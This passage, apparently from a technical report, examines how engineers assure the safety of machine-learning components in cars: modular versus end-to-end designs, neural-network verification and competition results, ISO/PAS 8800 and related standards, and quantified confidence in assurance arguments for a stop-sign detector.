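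| What does the log reveal after a simulated collision? | Which part lost the vehicle | A bad path |

The calculation that braking interruptions must total less than 1.97 seconds concerns only the car, its brakes and the obstacle, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this step applicable to any architecture. Engineers can therefore set a clear requirement for an end-to-end model and test the whole model against it. But they lose the intermediate steps that would have let them work out how good each part has to be.

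With those steps, a carmaker can send a supplier a limit on how often the detector may miss 24 of 56 frames, and the supplier can test the detector without owning the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also expect separate tests to be more thorough for the same budget. Their 500 simulated approaches took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer because they had already used the model of the car to find the worst moment for the misses. They estimate that trying random error sequences would have taken many times more runs.

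Modules also have drawbacks. Pitale and colleagues mention complex interfaces and errors that cascade from module to module. Suppose the detector's distances in two successive frames are wrong by 25 centimetres in opposite directions. At ten frames a second, a tracker that calculates speed from them is wrong by 5 m/s, so the planner may treat the stopped vehicle as if it were driving away. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but makes the tracker slower to respond.

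Interfaces also discard information. A detector might pass on only objects it detects with at least 50 percent confidence. If it detects a child half hidden behind a van with 40 percent confidence, the planner never receives that detection, although a cautious planner would have slowed down. An end-to-end model can learn to use such weak evidence.

These are good reasons to consider an end-to-end design, but Pitale and colleagues give no collision or error rates for either design, so their argument doesn't show that removing the interfaces makes a car safer. Analysts can also address both drawbacks of the modular design. They can list the confidence threshold on one line of an FMEA, with an obvious remedy, and engineers can measure the speed error. In their 2025 overview of driving software, Pitale and colleagues found that the time-critical parts of perception and control still used older,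 specialised networks, and that models combining images and language did not yet run any of these parts alone.

Hybrid designs, such as the motorway model in UniSTPA, keep recognisable modules but train them together. Pitale and colleagues say that hybrids lose less information while remaining interpretable.

How much a readable output helps depends on what the planner receives. In the HySAFE-AI reference design, a decoder can turn the network's prediction into video, but the planner takes its input from the encoder and the U-Net. The video might show a pedestrian who has no effect on the planned path, and an engineer who checked only the video would miss the problem. A guarantee about the readable output protects the car only if the planner has no other input, but then the planner loses any information that the readable output leaves out.

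If developers use joint training and reward only safe and smooth driving, the number labelled "distance" may settle 3 metres below the true distance, because this makes the planner brake earlier. The car drives well, but a new planner or monitor that is later built to use this number as the true distance will get the wrong value. Developers therefore have to train and test the intermediate outputs against measured distances, as they would in a modular design.

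### Proving a property for every input in a region

Tests cover single inputs. With formal verification, engineers try to prove that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the property as

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

where X is the region, f is the network and ψ is the requirement on its output. A program called a verifier searches for an input in X that violates the requirement. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete failure to study. If it can rule out that one exists, the property holds.

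A tiny network, extended from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, shows how this works. It takes two scaled sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and outputs a braking command in m/s²:

z = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The car must never brake harder than 3 m/s² in this region, because a lorry may be close behind. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step through the network. Each sum in brackets lies between −2 and 2, so each term lies between 0 and 2, and z between 0 and 4. Because 4 is above the limit, this doesn't prove that the car meets the requirement. The true maximum is only 2, because an x₂ that raises one term lowers the other, but the method treats the two terms as independent.

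The verifier can then split each input range at zero and repeat the calculation for the four smaller regions:

| x₁ | x₂ | First term at most | Second term at most | z at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The command stays within 3 m/s² in every region, so four short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. Large networks may need far more splits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the general problem is NP-complete, and a verifier that always reaches an answer may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Better methods track how the terms depend on the inputs, so they need fewer splits. In practice, a verifier often reaches its time limit and reports "unknown".

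### The networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

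| Network | Parameters | What varies in the input | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Five numbers for the aircraft's situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Pixel values | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Pixel values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, larger photographs | 138 million | Pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

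VGG16, the largest network, has the best result, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Its properties cover changes ranging from one pixel to all of them. The traffic sign networks are roughly a hundred times smaller and recognised 82 to 96 percent of German signs, but the winning tool could not prove any property for them. It found a harmful change in 36 of 45 cases, and these counterexamples are also useful to a safety engineer.

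The two transformers in the image classification benchmark are still far smaller than a driving model. They have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while GAIA-2, one of the two systems behind the HySAFE-AI reference design, contains a transformer with 8.4 billion, about 110,000 times as many as the larger of the two. Memory is one obstacle to analysing larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. They divided the work between two graphics processors. One method halved the memory but gave much looser bounds for deeper networks, while another left the bounds unchanged but reduced memory by only 34 to 39 percent.

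Developers can also train networks so that proofs become easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the CIFAR-10 networks trained this way that Ladner and colleagues list classified 83.5 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0 percent safe against changes of 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 255. For changes of 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 percent, and few engineers would accept such low accuracy in a car.

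Verifiers are programs and contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs.

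### Pixel changes and pedestrians

In most of the image proofs, the region contains every picture that differs from one recorded picture by at most a few brightness steps per pixel. Suppose the picture shows a woman in a dark coat in front of a light wall, and the proof allows changes of 8 steps. If she moves half a metre to the side, some pixels change from 200 to 30, so the new picture is far outside the region. A picture of anyone else is outside it too. The proof shows that slight noise cannot make the network miss this woman in this picture. A proof about pedestrians in general would require a written definition of which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is why developers train networks for this task.

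Some benchmarks come closer to the physical world. In one, each region contains the views from a camera that moves or turns very slightly in a room, for example by up to 10 micrometres in either direction. The winning tool proved 93 of 100 properties over such regions. But covering one metre of travel in a single room would take 50,000 regions, each 20 micrometres wide.

Another approach places an image generator in front of the network, so that the input region is defined by physical quantities instead of pixels. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates roughly the same distance from the picture. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12.

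The most useful example for an architecture analysis is a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The verifier checks that the network's steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple formula. The winning tool proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a violation in the other. An analyst can use such a proof as a guarantee in the assume-guarantee rule, because the next part of the system then receives a command with known limits. But the images in the proof come from a generator with only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it may not cover a scene such as a puddle reflecting the sun.

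### Evidence from the network's internal numbers

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Their findings could, in principle, supply the specification that the blocks lack. According to Pitale and colleagues, ISO's standard on the safety of the intended functionality already includes interpretability analysis as a way to assess a network's decisions.

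An architecture analysis needs specific findings. Suppose researchers discover a group of numbers inside the network that rises whenever a person stands at the kerb. They would first have to show that these numbers affect the car's behaviour, for instance by keeping them low and observing that the car no longer slows. They would then have to predict which new images will leave the numbers low even though a person is there. If the predictions hold, engineers can add "kerb signal stays low in backlight" to a fault tree and measure how often it happens. They would also need to know whether the network can detect the person by another route, because this decides whether the event belongs under an OR gate or an AND gate. Whether such a route exists is the hardest thing to establish, because of the incomplete decoding that Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe.

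Even a well-understood signal might make a poor alarm. If the signal were low for 90 percent of missed people but also in 2 percent of ordinary images, a camera taking 30 images a second would produce over 2,000 false alarms an hour. Engineers would have to combine the signal with other signs of trouble or require it to stay low for many images in a row, which would delay the alarm.

In 2026, Dario and colleagues tested an out-of-model-scope monitor, which uses the network's internal numbers, on runway images. It separated wrong detections from correct ones better than the other two monitors, so the internal numbers carried some information about errors, but it caught only a fifth of them. An engineer could enter that share as a coverage figure for landings like those in the test. Extending the fault tree into the network would require a known mechanism and the conditions in which it fails,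 and this monitor identifies neither.

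## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

None of the methods described so far can prove that a car with a learned component is safe, so someone has to judge whether their combined results are good enough. Standards bodies and regulators publish documents that guide this judgement, but most of those that cover learned components are new or unfinished.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has had its own document since December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning. Engineers still use ISO 26262 for random hardware failures and ordinary systematic faults. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses performance insufficiencies by extending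 the standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

The document sets no failure probability that every learned component must meet. ISO explains in the introduction to an August 2024 draft that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project therefore builds its own assurance argument, the structured case that its system is safe enough. This makes the document flexible, but assessors have no fixed threshold for rejecting a weak case.

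Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology and of measures to make it safe. Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, restates the requirements for this phase in a worked example for BSI (Hawkins, 2025, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). Engineers must justify that the chosen technology can meet the safety requirements. They then select measures to help each component meet its share of those requirements, and others to reduce the risk from remaining errors. These measures can be architectural, such as a monitor, or part of development, such as more varied training data. Engineers must also argue that the combination is effective. An assessor could therefore ask Pitale and colleagues for measurements to support the near-perfect detection scores in HySAFE-AI.

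Engineers must also analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. Analysing the elements is clearly practicable for a detector, a tracker and a planner with readable interfaces. For a network whose blocks exchange latent representations, a carmaker could argue that it isn't practicable and analyse only the outputs. That argument would be fair given what engineers can do at present, but the design that is hardest to understand may then get the least analysis. An annex on architectural and development measures includes a section on the qualitative and quantitative analysis of AI architectures, which contains guidance rather than requirements and takes up at most about two pages in the draft. Another annex contains an example of STPA.

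Clause 13 covers the safety analysis, which concentrates on insufficiencies of the AI system. The team responsible for the whole vehicle still does the hazard analysis. Part of the clause covers analysis based on test results. This suits learned components, because engineers who cannot predict a network's errors from a drawing can still look for patterns in the errors they observe. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the vehicle team, which can restrict the operational design domain or add a safeguard.

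Clause 8.6, about a page long, covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), written while ISO/PAS 8800 was still a proposal, describes two lines of argument that help explain how these roles differ. In one, developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and in the other, that dangerous outputs are rare enough to meet a numerical target.

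The braking car could need both qualitative and quantitative evidence. Suppose its network is allowed to miss at most one person in 100,000. About 300,000 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure with 95 percent confidence, but they would not show that the developers had considered a cheap change that halves the misses. A record of every improvement the developers tried would provide qualitative evidence, but the network might still miss too many people. The 2022 paper warns that developers who rely on test results alone may be unable to show that they meet the target, and may then abandon a useful system. It proposes adding other kinds of quantitative evidence, including evidence from operation.

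### Documents for industry and aviation

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, applies to all industries. According to ISO's summary, engineers classify a system by the task the AI performs and by how far they can use existing standards to demonstrate its safety. For Class I systems, existing standards are enough. TR 5469 also describes patterns of architectural redundancy, which ISO/PAS 8800 adapts for cars.

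A technical report contains only guidance, so ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Part 3 of TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April 2026.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and planned a second for 2026. The notice is a consultation draft, so it is not yet binding. The guidance ED-324/ARP6983 comes from the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee in which Pai reported the dispute over failure rates.

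| Document | Status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published December 2024 | A mixture: rigorous process, architectural measures, and numerical targets set by the project |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (all industries) | Published 2024, guidance only | A mixture of process measures and containment through redundancy |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (all industries) | Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 | Probably a similar mixture, but as requirements |
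| EASA NPA 2025-07 (aviation) | Proposal, with a second planned for 2026 | Mainly rigorous process; an earlier EASA draft paper also accepted failure rates for trained models |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Unpublished in June 2026, planned for the end of the year | Mainly rigorous process; the committee was divided over failure rates in 2023 |

Combining different kinds of evidence is sensible because each covers a weakness of the others. Assessors cannot tell from a careful training process how often a detector fails in fog, and a measured failure rate may stop applying when the roads change. But the requirements that Hawkins restates do not specify how much measured reliability can make up for a weak process, or the reverse, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same car.

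### An assurance argument for a stop-sign detector

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if valid evidence supports every claim, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). Hawkins shows how engineers can collect that evidence for a network that recognises road signs.

The work starts with the vehicle. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs on a typical route, engineers work out how often the car may miss a single sign. They then consider the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision program needs. This leads to three requirements for the detector:

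- It detects a stop sign in the correct place in 95 percent of frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path.
- It avoids false detections in more than 99 percent of frames without a sign (the most natural reading of an ambiguous sentence).
- It locates the sign to within 1.2 metres.

The second requirement allows errors in 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that means a false stop sign about every three seconds, so other parts of the car have to filter these out. The first requirement has the same weakness as Pai's per-image limit. A detector that always finds 19 of 20 signs and never finds the twentieth would meet it, if each sign appears in the same number of frames. Pai also limits missed signs directly, which none of Hawkins's three requirements does.

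Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score that developers can use during training. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which depends on missed signs, false detections and the position of the boxes. However, a detector that never raises a false alarm can score 0.90 while missing 10 percent of signs, twice as many as the first requirement allows.

Hawkins says that engineers must justify the threshold against all three requirements. For safety, they need to know that a box too far from the sign's true position always fails the score. His check for position would instead show the converse, that a box that fails the score is too far from the true position.

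The complete argument might look like this. Hawkins develops the claims about the learned component, while the architecture claim draws on his description of the car:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the detector is safe enough for this car | All the claims below, plus a separate case for the computer hardware | Whether anyone has checked that the two cases fit together |
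| Architecture: the rest of the car contains the detector's errors | Pre-processing rejects dark or noisy images, and other channels supply information about the road | The object database has limited space and might discard a real sign |
| Requirements: a score of 0.90 is high enough | Calculations that link the score to the vehicle's requirements | The score allows too many misses |
| Data: the images represent British roads | About 52,000 German images, with irrelevant signs removed and labels checked | A different camera took them, and some weather is synthetic |
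| Model: the developers chose a suitable network | A log of the candidates and the reasons for the choice | The network started with weights from an autonomous truck |
| Verification: the detector works in difficult conditions | Tests on images from people outside the development team | The published haze test reaches the required score only up to a certain level |

The earlier methods supply evidence for the architecture claim. An FMEA can show what happens if the pre-processing accepts an image it should reject. STPA could reveal the problem with the database, which is designed to discard objects when it is full. A fault tree would show which missed signs lead directly to the car not stopping.

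The data claim is weaker than the number of images suggests. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must represent every viable combination of these, out of 1,728 in total. With 43 classes of sign, 52,000 images provide only about 1,200 per class. Even if some combinations are impossible, there wouldn't be many pictures of a damaged, half-hidden stop sign in heavy rain. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare. Those images help only if the generated rain affects the network as real rain does.

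For verification, the team included more images from extreme conditions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score is not a failure probability for ordinary driving, because the test set does not follow the operational profile. In fog, the aim was to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but the published test includes no human results. It compares the network with the 0.90 threshold, which the network reaches up to a haze level of 0.5.

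If fog remains a problem, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. That leaves doubt about a different part of the argument, whether the car can reliably recognise that level.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

In ISO's example argument, engineers address such doubts in words, by attaching a separate argument at "assurance claim points" for trusting a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, in which researchers assign numbers to the parts of an argument and use them to calculate confidence in the top claim.

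Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, do this with subjective logic. Burton also chairs the ISO working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. In subjective logic, an opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If r results support the statement and s results contradict it, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

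uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a customary weight that makes uncertainty high when there are few results. Without any results, uncertainty is 1.

Suppose a detector has to recognise 95 percent of stop signs. The last column below is calculated from the beta distribution that corresponds to each opinion, assuming that the signs are independent and that every recognition rate was equally likely before the test.

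| Signs recognised | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability that the true rate is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 28% |
| 95 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 39% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 47% |
| 98 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 89% |

The first three tests all produce a recognition rate of 95 percent, but the opinions show how much more is known after 1,000 signs than after 20. The belief value is easy to misread as the probability that the detector meets the 95 percent requirement. A belief of 0.93 concerns whether the detector will recognise a sign, and the probability that it meets the requirement is only 39 percent in that case. For the safety case, an assessor needs the probability of meeting the requirement, which is in the last column.

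Herd and Burton also allow for doubts about the test data. Suppose a reviewer checks 18 of the test images and finds that 16 represent the road well and 2 do not. The opinion about the data is then 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Under the discounting rule they use, engineers multiply the belief and disbelief about the detector by 0.8 and assign the rest to uncertainty. For the test with 95 of 100 signs, belief falls from 0.93 to 0.75 and uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Disbelief does not rise, because a poor test set doesn't show that the detector is poor. In their experiments, single figures for common metrics tended to overestimate a model's performance.

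Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the calculation to a whole argument. They assign each link between a claim and its support a separate opinion about whether the inference holds. In their small example, every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the supporting claim is true. With three pieces of evidence that have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because each link adds some doubt.

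The result also depends on how engineers combine the claims. One claim in the example has no evidence, but Herd and colleagues treat it as extra support for a claim that already has some, so the missing evidence does not lower belief. If both claims had to be true, belief at that point would fall from 0.86 to about 0.29 by the usual formula. Someone has to decide which reading is right before calculating belief.

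### Do the numbers only restate judgement?

Critics can reply that an expert who enters 0.95 for a link is only giving an opinion, and that the calculation makes it look like a measurement. Herd and Burton cite a related concern from Denney and colleagues, who worked with Bayesian networks and found it problematic to quantify confidence and choose prior distributions from subjective judgement alone.

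Herd and Burton answer that subjective logic can use both test counts and expert judgement. The formula converts test counts into opinions, while experts choose from verbal categories of likelihood and confidence that correspond to particular opinions. Each opinion also records uncertainty as a separate number, so an expert who doesn't know can say so instead of choosing a probability of 50 percent.

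This answer is convincing for test results, where anyone can check the counts, but less so for the links. Herd and colleagues chose the 0.95 in their example and largely left out methods for obtaining such values. Translating "very likely" into a number is also a judgement. The numbers are still useful for comparisons, because engineers can change one and see how much confidence in the top claim changes. If that confidence barely changes, the experts don't need to agree on the value. Engineers could also update the opinions with data from the road, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes.

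Shared evidence is a more serious problem than imprecise opinions. Some rules for combining opinions require independent evidence, and Herd and colleagues accept that real arguments often violate this requirement, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. If an engineer enters the test with 95 of 100 signs twice, as two independent sources, uncertainty falls from 0.02 to 0.01 even though there is no new evidence. Subjective logic has a different rule for dependent evidence, but engineers have to notice the dependence before they can apply it.

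The work involved also deters people. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how long it would take to assess confidence in an argument with about 350 elements. Their own method, Certus, which lets users choose from nine verbal levels of belief, would take 13 hours. A method using Bayesian networks would take 14 hours, and one using Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of subjective logic, would take 26 hours.

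These times are modelled rather than measured. Diemert and Weber assume that a user takes five minutes to assign each value to a piece of evidence, so the 132 pieces of evidence account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method takes so much longer mainly because it needs two values for each piece, which they assume doubles the time. Five minutes may be enough to check whether someone has approved a document, but it is very little time to judge whether a test set represents British roads in winter.

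### Applying the document in practice

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve professionals about ISO/PAS 8800 and related standards, then asked six others to evaluate their recommendations. Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the researchers found no company that had formally adopted it. The law does not require it, and one participant expected its requirements to change as readers comment on the first version, so a company that adapts its process now may have to adapt it again.

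Since so few people had used ISO/PAS 8800, much of the discussion concerned ISO 26262. One participant objected to FMEA for software because software usually has "millions of failure modes". This is a valid objection to a table that lists every possible error in the code, but it applies less to a table of functions, where one entry, "no box around a person", covers every internal error with that effect.

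The pace of development is another problem. ISO/PAS 8800 follows the V-model, in which engineers write requirements first and test against them later, while many software teams work in short cycles and change requirements as they go. One participant described teams that write the program first and do the hazard analysis afterwards, when the design is harder to change. Another said that nobody can produce a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors usually accept evidence that a company is doing some of the work. The same participant claimed that companies declare compliance with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a declaration of compliance is weak evidence without the supporting analyses.

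Offering more variants greatly increases the work. Participants described cars in which so many control units depend on one another that engineers cannot replace one without checking its software against the others. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend offering fewer variants and adding conformance checks at fixed points in each development cycle.

Participants also saw a use for AI tools, especially for collecting scattered evidence into a safety case. Everyone in the second round rejected full automation, mainly because a person or a company has to be accountable for the result. One participant warned that an AI-written hazard analysis can read well and still be technically wrong. Such an error would be particularly dangerous in an assurance argument, because a busy reviewer may check that the analysis exists without repeating it.

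Two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden. Several participants argue for compliance as part of their job, so they may have understated the problems. For the second round, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld selected five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, which cover safety planning, assurance arguments, requirements, data, and verification and validation. They left out clauses 10 and 13, so the thesis provides little evidence about how companies choose architectural measures or analyse the safety of AI systems under ISO/PAS 8800.
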